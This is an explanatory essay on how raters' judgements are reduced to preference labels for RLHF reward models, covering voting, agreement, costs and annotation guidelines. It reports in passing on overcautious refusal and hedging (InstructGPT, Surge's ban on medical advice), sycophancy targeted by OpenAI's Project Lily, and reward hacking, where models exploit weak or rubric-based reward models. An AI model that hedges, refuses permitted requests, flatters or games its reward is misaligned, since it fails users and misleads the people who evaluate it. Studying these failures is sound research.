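# How annotator judgement is represented in preference data for reward modelling

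## How a rater's judgement becomes training data

A reward model is a program that gives a chatbot's answer a single number for how good it is. Companies that build language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products, adjust the models until their answers score higher. The scores are based on the judgement of paid workers, who compare pairs of answers. A database stores which answer each worker picked, and developers fit the reward model to those picks. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

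A prompt is the text a user types, and a response is the text the language model produces from it. A rater is anyone who compares or scores responses for a developer, such as a crowdworker, a contractor or a doctor hired for medical questions. The rater's judgement is everything they think about the responses. A preference label is the part of that judgement the developer stores, usually a small part.

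Developers ask raters to compare answers because nobody has managed to write a formula for what makes an answer good. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy for that formula. The proxy is workable because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### The four steps of RLHF

The developer starts with a set of prompts and has a language model generate two or more responses to each. Lambert advises using the model being trained or a closely related one, because models phrase things differently and labels on one model's text are a less reliable guide to another's.

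Raters then see the prompt with two responses side by side and pick the better one. In a multi-turn conversation, they normally judge only the last response. Developers tend to buy this work from data vendors. Lambert sketches how a small contract of about $500,000 might run: the buyer and vendor agree on written instructions, labels arrive in weekly batches over roughly six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more data from the early batches because their quality is poor.

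Next the developer fits the reward model, often by modifying an existing language model to output a single number instead of text. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes the usual rule that the response the rater picked in each stored pair should get the higher score. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater picks one response over the other.

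Raters take no part in the last step. The language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely and the low-scoring kinds less likely. Developers want a reward model because this step involves more responses than human raters could probably score. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a training run with 8,192 responses in each update, and NVIDIA built the later stages on the model from after 120 updates. By that point, a reward model or an automatic checker had evaluated each of nearly a million responses.

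Developers often repeat the process, collecting new labels on new responses from the improved model. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

The procedure rests on assumptions that usually go unstated. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, list three: each rater has a preference about the response, the task captures that preference, and pooling recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They accept this as a reasonable approximation when one response is clearly better. They worry about questions of value and ambiguous cases, and much ordinary advice-giving is ambiguous.

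### What the rater thought and what the database holds

A rater who chooses the better response also has reasons for the choice, a strength of preference, and some degree of confidence. Strength and confidence are separate, since a rater may think that a response is far better if the user is seriously ill, but have no idea whether the user is ill. The rater also imagines a particular kind of person behind the prompt and applies some standard of what "better" means, usually without noticing. Guidelines that ask for the more "helpful" response do not settle the standard. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable.

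In a hypothetical example, a user writes, "I've had a headache for three days. What should I do?" Response A is short and calm, and suggests rest, water, an ordinary painkiller, and calling a doctor if the pain continues. Response B is long, covers possible causes and warning signs, and urges the user to see a doctor today. Five raters compare the two and mark the strength of their preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong).

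| Rater | Picks | Strength | Main reason | Confidence | User the rater imagines | "Better" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | Someone in pain can take it in at a glance | Fairly sure | A tired office worker | Easy to use |
| 2 | A | 1 | B would frighten people over what is probably tension | Unsure | An anxious person | Reassuring |
| 3 | A | 1 | A visit today costs money that many people lack | Unsure | Someone without insurance | Practical |
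| 4 | B | 3 | After three days a doctor should take a look | Sure | Someone who puts off appointments | Safe |
| 5 | B | 3 | Only B goes through the warning signs | Sure | Someone who will read every line | Complete |

Three raters pick A and two pick B. If the developer goes by majority vote, the five judgements become one line:

```
{"prompt": "I've had a headache for three days. What should I do?", "chosen": "[text of response A]", "rejected": "[text of response B]"}
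```

This line is accurate, since most of the raters picked A. But someone who opens the file later can't tell that the vote was three to two, that all three raters who picked A had only a weak preference, or that both raters who picked B were thinking of the user's health. Adding up preference strengths instead of counting votes would give B six points against A's three and reverse the label, though this relies on the doubtful assumption that one rater's 3 is worth three of another's 1. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" response is only the better of the two shown, and that both may be wrong.

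Some datasets don't use a majority vote to decide their labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the sources of labels in recent preference benchmarks: a majority of several people for HelpSteer3, a public dataset from NVIDIA; one person for WQ-LMArena, a set of writing samples; and a count of upvotes for LitBench, a set of social media replies. If a single rater picked at random had judged the headache pair, there would have been a two in five chance that the file named B as the chosen response.

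Real records look much like the invented one. Oprea and Bâra write each item as a prompt, a preferred response and a non-preferred response. They observe that raters weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity all at once, while the reward model receives one signal with no breakdown. The rest of the judgement is sometimes missing because nobody asked for it, but some developers ask and then leave the answers out of the training records. Under the guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a project on long reports that AI systems compile from research, 16 raters had to note what each request called for, including its intended audience. They then compared two reports on four dimensions and wrote down the main reason for their choice. The resulting preference dataset consists of triples of query, accepted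 report and rejected report.

The strength of a preference is often discarded too. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which raters placed each preference on an eight-point scale, which the researchers then reduced to a binary signal for the reward model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, instead used strength to select its test pairs. Its raters chose from five points, ranging from "A much better" to "B much better", and could add notes. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and favoured the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Because the "slightly better" answers were less consistent, the study tested models only on the "much better" pairs. Applying that filter to each rater's answer in the headache example would remove all three votes for A and leave B the unanimous winner.

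Some projects record more than the rater's verdict. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about what AI agents should disclose, each annotation contains a verdict, yes-or-no labels for whether each response leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs, a description of the leak or omission, and a written rationale. Each training prompt had two to six raters, with an average of 2.47. According to Lambert, such records remain less common because a richer signal requires a more complicated collection process.

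### Where people still supply the labels

Programs now do part of raters' work, and how much they do depends mainly on whether a task has an answer that a program can check. Mathematics and coding tasks usually do. A program compares the result with a known solution or runs the code against tests, and the outcome serves directly as the reward, so no rater has to compare responses. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses the method's usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

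Automatic checks can also produce preference pairs. Lambert notes that if a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a developer can generate one poem with that instruction and one without it, and store the first as chosen. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), another NVIDIA project, manufactured bad answers by giving a strong model a slightly off-topic version of a prompt, so that its fluent response missed the point of the original. It then paired these responses with good ones from a weaker model. Its training set of 82,000 pairs included both these and human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. In the manufactured pairs, the label comes from how the developer built the pair, not from a rater's judgement.

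Advice, conversation and creative writing have no answer key, so a person or, increasingly, a language model has to judge the responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a large language model takes the rater's place and its judgement is stored as the usual triple of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. The triple alone does not show whether a person or a model made the choice. The pipeline's developers say they wanted scalable, reproducible experiments and do not aim to replace human preferences fully.

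A more structured option is the rubric, a list of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies one at a time before a formula combines the results into a single reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, credits rubrics with extending reinforcement learning to creative writing and open-ended questions. A rubric for the headache prompt might include "names the warning signs" and "avoids needless alarm". Whoever writes and weights those criteria largely decides between A and B before any judge sees the two responses.

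*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional reward models, which DeepSeek says require extensive human annotation, with a generative reward model. This is a language model that evaluates responses by producing text, guided here by rubrics. By DeepSeek's own assessment, this approach works better while using "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

NVIDIA's reports show that human labels still influence the AI judge. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company trained a generative reward model on HelpSteer3, part of a set of 140,000 human preferences from Arena (a public website where visitors compare chatbots), and synthetic safety data. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is larger, because NVIDIA had found that more capable language models increasingly exploit the weaknesses of a reward model, especially a small one. It can score two responses separately on each of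 several stated principles, but only its overall scores are used as the reward. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA instead used the average of the scores on each rubric as the reward. This gives the reasons behind a score more influence, though the language model still receives one number per response.

Nemotron 3.5 also gives a rough idea of how large a part preference training now plays in a new model. NVIDIA trained several specialist models and had the final model imitate them. The chat specialist, trained mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data, supplied 20% of the prompts in the first stage of imitation and 30% in the second. A preference label therefore affects the released model indirectly, through a reward model that is used to train the specialist the final model imitates.

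Anthropic still pays people for the original task. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 refers to workers who help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", in a passage reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. The card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, also has a section on crowd workers.

Developers also still rely on people to judge whether training worked. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model for creative writing and other open-ended tasks without new human annotations, and reported that human judges preferred its creative writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show why some outside check is useful in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without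 one preferred the original model. The trained model's responses had become more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with all its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Companies' official disclosures are too coarse for outsiders to work out the balance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists "synthetic data, and human-generated text" among the model's sources, and a preference label could fall under either heading.

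## Why developers use uniform labels

Developers have good reasons to standardise labels, even though reducing five judgements of the headache answers to one line looks wasteful. Standardisation means having every rater apply the same criteria and answer in the same format. The resulting labels may be better evidence of which response is better. They are also easier for a company that buys labels by the thousand to price, check and combine.

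### A signal that a program can use

Developers fit a reward model to raters' choices numerically, so they cannot use a written explanation, such as why response A would suit a tired office worker, until someone converts it into a number.

The calculation also needs many labels. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each doubling of the data raised the models' accuracy at predicting raters' choices by only about 1.1%. With gains that small, a developer has to pool labels from many people, which assumes that one rater's vote for A means the same as another's.

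The need for numbers doesn't by itself explain why developers keep only the winner. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They stored each choice as two numbers that add up to one: 1 and 0 if the rater preferred the first clip, or 0.5 and 0.5 if the rater called the clips equal. Their training formula would also have accepted 0.6 and 0.4, which is how the five raters split over the headache answers.

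### Comparing and scoring

Psychologists worked out how to build a scale from simple comparisons long before anyone trained a reward model. In 1927, L. L. Thurstone introduced the law of comparative judgment, a mathematical model for measuring things that have no ruler, such as how heavy a weight feels or how strongly a statement opposes capital punishment. Thurstone assumed that the same object strikes a person a little differently each time. Two weights that feel nearly the same will therefore divide people's answers, while two very different weights will produce near-unanimity. The size of the split gives the distance between them:

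$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the positions of the two objects on the scale, and $\sigma$ is how much the felt difference varies from one judgement to the next. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a distance into a probability. A and B share a position if people pick A half the time, and A is one $\sigma$ above B if they pick it 84% of the time. Nobody has to score either object. The Bradley-Terry model works the same way but uses a slightly different curve.

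Developers can use Thurstone's law to derive a scale from comparisons. Whether people compare more consistently than they score is a separate, empirical question. Christiano and colleagues say they used comparisons mainly because they found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores, but they give no figures. When they tested which format trains a better model, comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, and neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the labels in that test, so the results don't show how consistent people are. The researchers attribute the robot result to rewards that varied widely in size, which made exact scores hard for the model to predict.

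*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 OpenAI paper, describes problems with asking people to score text. The researchers first had raters score samples from 1 to 10, but later had them pick the best of four instead. Two good raters would often use the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert their scores before combining them. Raters also shifted their scores over time as the model's output changed. When most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless rater could escape detection by giving 7s and 8s too. The researchers accepted that a score can hold more information than a choice, but they gave up scoring partly because they found it hard to tell who was doing it well.

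### Teaching raters a shared standard

The raters and the researchers still wanted different things after the format changed. When raters in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, they agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% of the time, against 25% by chance. The resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the post. Even so, in 96% of cases, a majority of three raters preferred its summary to one written by a person. The researchers pointed out that checking for copying is very easy, so raters who mainly checked for copying could work quickly.

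Stiennon and colleagues tried to prevent this the following year. They first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few raters, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. During paid training, new raters learned immediately, for some comparisons, which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. During the main work, raters could raise difficult cases in a chat room or at office hours. They also wrote down their interpretation of each summary before reading the original post, which revealed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

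On the comparisons that the researchers labelled most heavily, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the raters were about as close to the researchers as the researchers were to one another. Over the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. These figures are far higher than those from 2019, partly because two people choosing between two summaries will agree half the time by chance.

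This is good evidence that a developer can bring raters close to a chosen standard. It is weaker evidence about how to do so, because the researchers changed several things at once and dismissed the lowest-performing raters. Agreement also does not make a label correct. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, and on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have exposed mistakes, or one researcher may have deferred to another. Stiennon and colleagues also thought researchers' labels were probably the wrong standard for tasks where people disagree about what the model should do.

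Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, say that whether a developer should want raters to agree depends on why they disagree. They call disagreement noise if it comes from mistakes, lapses of attention or unclear instructions, and signal if it comes from the raters' own beliefs and experiences. If two people count how often the name Susan appears in a document and get different totals, at least one of them made a mistake. If they differ over whether a sentence is sexist, both may have read it carefully, and a developer who forces them to agree loses information. In the headache example, a rater who overlooked the warning signs in response B would add noise, while the rater who picked A because many people can't afford a doctor's visit would add signal, although the stored label would be identical.

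To reduce noise, Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short tasks, clear instructions and a small pilot study. The advice is sensible, but they base it on established practice and don't test it. In their case study, 80 people judged whether questions on contentious subjects called for a subjective or value-based answer. All 80 had worked through an example and a practice question, and the researchers had excluded six others who failed an attention check. Agreement was still only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell how much noise the training removed or how much of the remaining disagreement was signal.

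Kraus and Kroll also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They retell the story of UCLA researchers who classified television programmes by violence and focused intently on consistent labels. The researchers achieved consistency, but their labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### What a click costs

Collecting annotators' reasons costs much more than collecting their choices alone. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study on simulating individual raters, 21 people each judged 100 items for helpfulness, and a choice took them 57.4 seconds on average. They then explained their reasoning aloud, which brought the total to 332.7 seconds per item. Kraus and Kroll paid participants $4.00 for a survey that took under ten minutes, or at least $24 an hour. At $24 an hour, a choice in *PERSONAJUDGE* would cost 38 cents, and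 a choice with spoken reasons would cost $2.22.

Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. At these rates, one that size would cost about $25,000 for the choices alone and $144,000 with reasons, and the raters' time would rise from about 1,030 hours to 5,990. Neither total includes the vendor's margin or the labels a buyer discards. Written reasons might well cost more than spoken ones, because most people type more slowly than they talk. The 38 cents per choice is at least realistic, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, estimates that each of its labelled pairs cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

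Some richer labels take only slightly more work to collect, though, rather than six times as much. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters chose between two responses and also marked specific passages, including ones they disliked. This took only 9% longer than choosing alone.

| Study | Addition to the choice | Choice alone | Choice and addition |
|---|---|---|---|
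| *PERSONAJUDGE* | Spoken reasons | 57 seconds, $0.38 | 333 seconds, $2.22 |
| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | Marked passages | 419 seconds, $2.79 | 455 seconds, $3.03 |

(The dollar figures apply the same $24 an hour to both studies.)

Marking a passage is less work than explaining a decision, but the main difference is probably how much the raters who marked passages had to read anyway. They had to read a deliberately difficult query and two long responses before they could choose, and by then they had largely worked out what they disliked. The researchers could also build extra training pairs from the disliked passages, so each task produced an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one.

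In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made the economic case for comparisons using a task that required almost no reading. Their raters watched very short clips and answered in three to five seconds. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Asking for even one sentence of explanation would have multiplied that cost. As responses get longer, reading takes up a larger share of the cost, so a developer saves proportionally less by asking only for a click.

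Developers may also need fewer human labels than they once did. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, human effort accounted for only a couple of percent of the final training pool, and programs curated the rest. The developers attribute most of the performance improvement to the human share. A company that needs so few human labels could afford to spend more on each one.

### Checking suppliers and raters

Lambert reports that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what their contracts required until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Buyers need a way to check the data they receive, and uniform labels make this simple because anyone can count how often two sets of labels match.

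Scale AI, the data-labelling company that handled quality control for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had a small group of trusted raters label a large set of items and kept those on which several raters agreed. It then mixed these items into the freelancers' ordinary work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. When labels went straight into training, the reward model might already have learned from some of a poor rater's labels by the time Scale identified that person.

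Stiennon and colleagues avoided this by collecting labels in large batches. Each rater received 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters. Most batches also included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same early model. A change in how often raters favoured one side would show that their standards had shifted. That rate stayed roughly constant, which gave the researchers some grounds for hiring new raters and still training on all the labels together.

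These checks detect carelessness and drift, but not a mistake that the trusted raters share. The raters who rewarded copying might have passed them easily. A richer format might even make auditing easier. The researchers on the 2019 project suggested, but did not try, asking raters to describe a problem with a summary instead of weighing all its faults against those of another summary. Two raters might name different problems, yet each could accept that the other's was real.

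### Accuracy and control

Sociologists call the comparison of different things by a common metric "commensuration", as when a school marks both an essay and a laboratory report out of 100. They study it as a form of power as well as a way of thinking, and they examine what is at stake when someone insists that two things can't be compared. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as incomparable, then left those pairs out of the database. Leaving them out does little harm when the clips show a simulated robot, but when a rater compares two pieces of medical advice, "these would suit different people" may be the most useful thing they can tell the developer.

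According to *World of Standards* (Timmermans and Epstein, 2010), standards aim to make the world equivalent across cultures, time and geography. Preference labels do this for raters' judgements, because a vote for summary A looks the same in the training data whichever country the rater comes from. When Stiennon and colleagues surveyed some of their raters, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and the others came from South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India.

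The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often turned to numerical rules because outsiders distrusted their personal judgement, not simply because the rules were more accurate. A developer is in much the same position as those outsiders when it works with a freelancer it has never met. It can check how often the freelancer agrees with other people, but not how carefully the freelancer read the two responses.

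The evidence for uniform labels is strongest on cost and on checking raters' work. A choice with reasons costs more to collect than a choice alone, sometimes six times as much, and the checks on raters depend on labels that a program can match. For accuracy, the evidence is stronger for training raters and combining several people's votes than for making the dataset as uniform as possible. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common answer from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected one label per comparison so that they could label more comparisons. Leaving out the raters who agreed with the researchers least did not improve the reward model, and leaving out the labels that raters felt less confident about made it worse.

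## Annotation guidelines and whose judgement they record

Annotation guidelines, the written instructions on what makes one response better than another, are the main way developers get raters to apply the same standard. A rater who follows them sets aside part of their own standard and applies someone else's. The stored label doesn't show whose standard the rater applied, so anyone who trains a reward model on it needs to know how much of the judgement came from the guidelines and how much from the rater.

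### Which criterion comes first

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors judged responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because that was what the researchers "really care about".

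The researchers had a practical reason for the difference. A model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and they worried it would start refusing innocent ones too. They also thought the right amount of refusing depended on the application, so they left the problem for later work.

Their evaluation instructions described a helpful response as one that answers the question the user meant to ask, in clear language and without rambling. A harmless response was one that causes no physical, psychological or social harm and gives no bad real-world advice. Raters normally had to rank the more truthful and harmless response higher. They could make an exception if the other response was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in "high stakes" domains such as loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice.

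This difference in priority could reverse the label in the headache example. Rater 1 picked response A as more helpful because someone in pain can take it in at a glance. Suppose rater 1 also thinks B is slightly safer because it lists warning signs. Rater 1 can still pick A under the training priority, but has to pick B under the evaluation instructions, since the exception doesn't cover medical advice. The vote then changes from three to two for A to three to two for B, although nobody has changed their mind about either response. Rater 2 could still vote for A, because raters decide what counts as harm and frightening someone is arguably psychological harm.

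Ouyang and colleagues saw behaviour in the finished model that fits the instructions they gave raters. The model usually did what the user asked even when this could cause harm, which they describe as perhaps its greatest limitation. One might expect this after training that put helpfulness first. The model also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that raters rewarded hedging because the instructions told them to reward humility, and that the reward model learned to do the same. This is plausible, but they didn't train a second model under different instructions to check.

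Clear instructions didn't produce uniform labels either. All 19 raters who answered an anonymous survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but the raters who labelled the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a supplier's template, has raters rank responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and explain in writing any trade-off they made. For example, a rater who ranks a response first because it is more accurate, despite thinking it somewhat harmful, has to write that down. If the customer keeps these explanations, someone reading the data later could see which labels depended on the order of priority.

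### How much "helpful" leaves open

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, because they wanted to test training methods rather than define those terms. The crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

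The researchers chose which crowdworkers to keep by how well they wrote, without checking whether their labels matched anyone else's. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. But when they made their selection, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

The researchers later compared their own labels with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples and found that they agreed about 63% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so this is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The raters whom Stiennon and colleagues trained to judge summaries reached 77%, a little over halfway.

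The loose definitions may not account for all of the disagreement, because the tasks also differed in other ways. Anthropic's crowdworkers could talk about anything, and the researchers noticed that choosing between responses became harder as conversations became more sophisticated. They also suspected that the 320 examples were a poor sample, because their reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices less well on these than on the full test set. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been noise in individual labels, which tends to average out when a model learns from thousands of them.

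Anthropic's raters also had less freedom than "as they saw fit" suggests. An expanded set of instructions told them to:

- fact-check specific claims and treat any web link with great suspicion
- expect empathy in a reply about a difficult personal situation, but a concise answer to a practical question
- never reward the assistant for pretending to look something up or ask a colleague
- expect more humility on important or sensitive questions, along with encouragement to seek expert advice.

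One worked example in the instructions compares two replies about introducing a new dog to a cat. Both give the same advice, but the rejected reply mentions the assistant's son Cody, who knows a lot about animals, while the preferred reply leaves out the invented family. Anthropic also discussed difficult cases with its regular raters on Slack.

Raters didn't always follow these instructions. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, although checking a link takes seconds. A developer who reads only the guidelines would therefore misjudge which responses the raters preferred.

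The guidelines also gave raters some influence over which comparisons entered the dataset. Raters were to choose a button near the middle of the scale if both responses were equally good or bad, and the researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest available preference. A rater who understood this could keep a pair of equally bad responses out of the dataset.

### Rules for particular subjects

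Some guidelines go much further and decide individual questions in advance. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes 83 pages of safety guidelines that Surge AI, a data-labelling company, left open to anyone with the link. Surge told the magazine that the guidelines were several years old and only for internal research, although it had last updated them in July 2024. The guidelines show how detailed such rules can become, but they are weaker evidence of what any particular chatbot learned.

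Under Surge's rules, a chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but can give a general explanation if the user asks how people do it. Surge based this distinction on the wording, but a rater relying on their own judgement might treat the two questions alike because much the same information answers both. Surge also made some decisions for raters on subjects where they might hold strong views. For example, it told them to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety".

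Surge still used raters' personal opinions to check whether they had understood its own view. It was loosening its rules at the time, and it warned raters who marked things as unsafe despite personally finding them fine that they "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". The warning covered only raters whose own views were more permissive than their reading of the rules, which fit Surge's aim of making raters more permissive.

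Surge banned all medical advice and required chatbots to reply with a disclaimer and tell the user to consult a healthcare professional. Both headache answers break this rule, since A suggests a painkiller and B goes through possible causes. Under the rule, the five raters' reasons for preferring one answer over the other would no longer matter.

| Guidelines | Rule that applies to the headache question | What a rater would do |
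|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, training | Helpfulness comes first | Could pick A as easier to use, even if B seemed safer |
| Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluation | Truthfulness and harmlessness come first, with no exception for medical advice | Pick whichever seems more accurate and less harmful |
| Bai and colleagues | Sensitive questions call for humility and a push towards expert advice | Probably lean towards B, though both answers mention a doctor |
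| Surge, as reported by Inc. | No medical advice | Reject both |

The developer may not even have set the standard in the guidelines. Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* describes a Surge spreadsheet of websites that workers on Anthropic's models could and could not use. The list allowed Bloomberg and the *New England Journal of Medicine* but barred *The New York Times* and Reddit. Anthropic said that its supplier had created the list "without our involvement". If so, raters applied a rule about trustworthy sources that neither they nor Anthropic had chosen.

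### Project Lily step by step

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a 404 Media article based on leaks, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' conversations and to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies. The internal documents he saw show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to flatter and agree with users, and to stop presenting itself as human.

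IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of the 404 Media investigation, describes the contractors' task. The contractor reads an anonymised excerpt of a conversation and an overview of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT, and summarises what the user was trying to accomplish. They then critique several versions of the reply and rate each from one to seven.

Writing the summary first makes the contractor decide what the request means before rating the responses. For the headache question, one contractor might write "wants relief from the pain" and another "wants to know whether this is serious". The first would probably rate A higher and the second B. In an ordinary preference dataset this would look like unexplained disagreement, but here a developer could find the reason in the summaries, if OpenAI stores them with the ratings.

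Contractors then have to rate by a house style instead of their own taste. According to IBTimes Australia, OpenAI wants fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained, professional language. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* also reports a rule against patronising tones and gives examples of the rule on human-like claims. ChatGPT may say "I found some information" but may not say "I know what that's like" or begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to". A contractor who finds "I know what that's like" comforting in a reply about a headache still has to mark the reply down, so the rating records OpenAI's preference instead of the contractor's.

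Tom's Hardware reports that contractors flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy. A pleasant, restrained reply to the headache question could therefore score highly despite a subtle medical error. That may be sensible if other teams check the facts, but it means the score doesn't measure overall quality.

One contractor complained to 404 Media about the rules. In IBTimes Australia's account, the guidelines change frequently and have at times contradicted one another, while Tom's Hardware describes them as often self-contradictory. This is one person's experience, and we can't tell from it how many ratings the changes affected. But if OpenAI tightened its rule on emojis in June, a contractor who followed the rules perfectly might give the same reply a six in May and a four in July. Anyone who pooled the two ratings would mistake the rule change for inconsistency by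 the contractor. Storing the version of the guidelines with each rating would prevent this with almost no extra work.

Ouyang and colleagues also revised their instructions during their project. Neither IBTimes Australia nor Tom's Hardware reports whether OpenAI uses Project Lily's ratings to train a reward model. It could also use them to compare versions of ChatGPT or to decide what to fix next.

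### Asking for a rule or for an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that anyone who collects labels on a subjective matter should decide in advance between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines, and their own opinions are a source of error. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive annotation.

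One experiment tested how much the instructions matter. Sixty raters were randomly divided into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Raters in the descriptive group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group decided whether it met the criteria for hate speech and had detailed guidelines to consult. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a one-sentence definition.

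| Group | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Set your feelings aside and follow detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Follow a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement among several raters for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often pairs of raters agreed, and $P_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance, given how often they used each label. The descriptive group's figures imply a $P_e$ of about 67%, which is high because one label was much more common than the other. Agreement of 74% is only a little better than chance.

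Raters in the control group had a definition to apply, but they agreed with each other no more than the raters who gave their own opinions. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Raters given a short definition apparently still use their own standard, even when asked to apply someone else's. This should concern developers whose guidelines only tell raters to choose the more "helpful" response.

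The detailed guidelines may not explain the whole gap between the prescriptive and control groups, because the researchers asked only the prescriptive group to disregard their feelings. The effect might also be smaller for chatbot responses. The researchers picked posts that had divided earlier raters, so there was plenty of disagreement to reduce. Hate speech is also a single category that a policy can define at length, while users ask chatbots about many subjects. High agreement shows only that raters followed the guidelines, which could themselves be bad.

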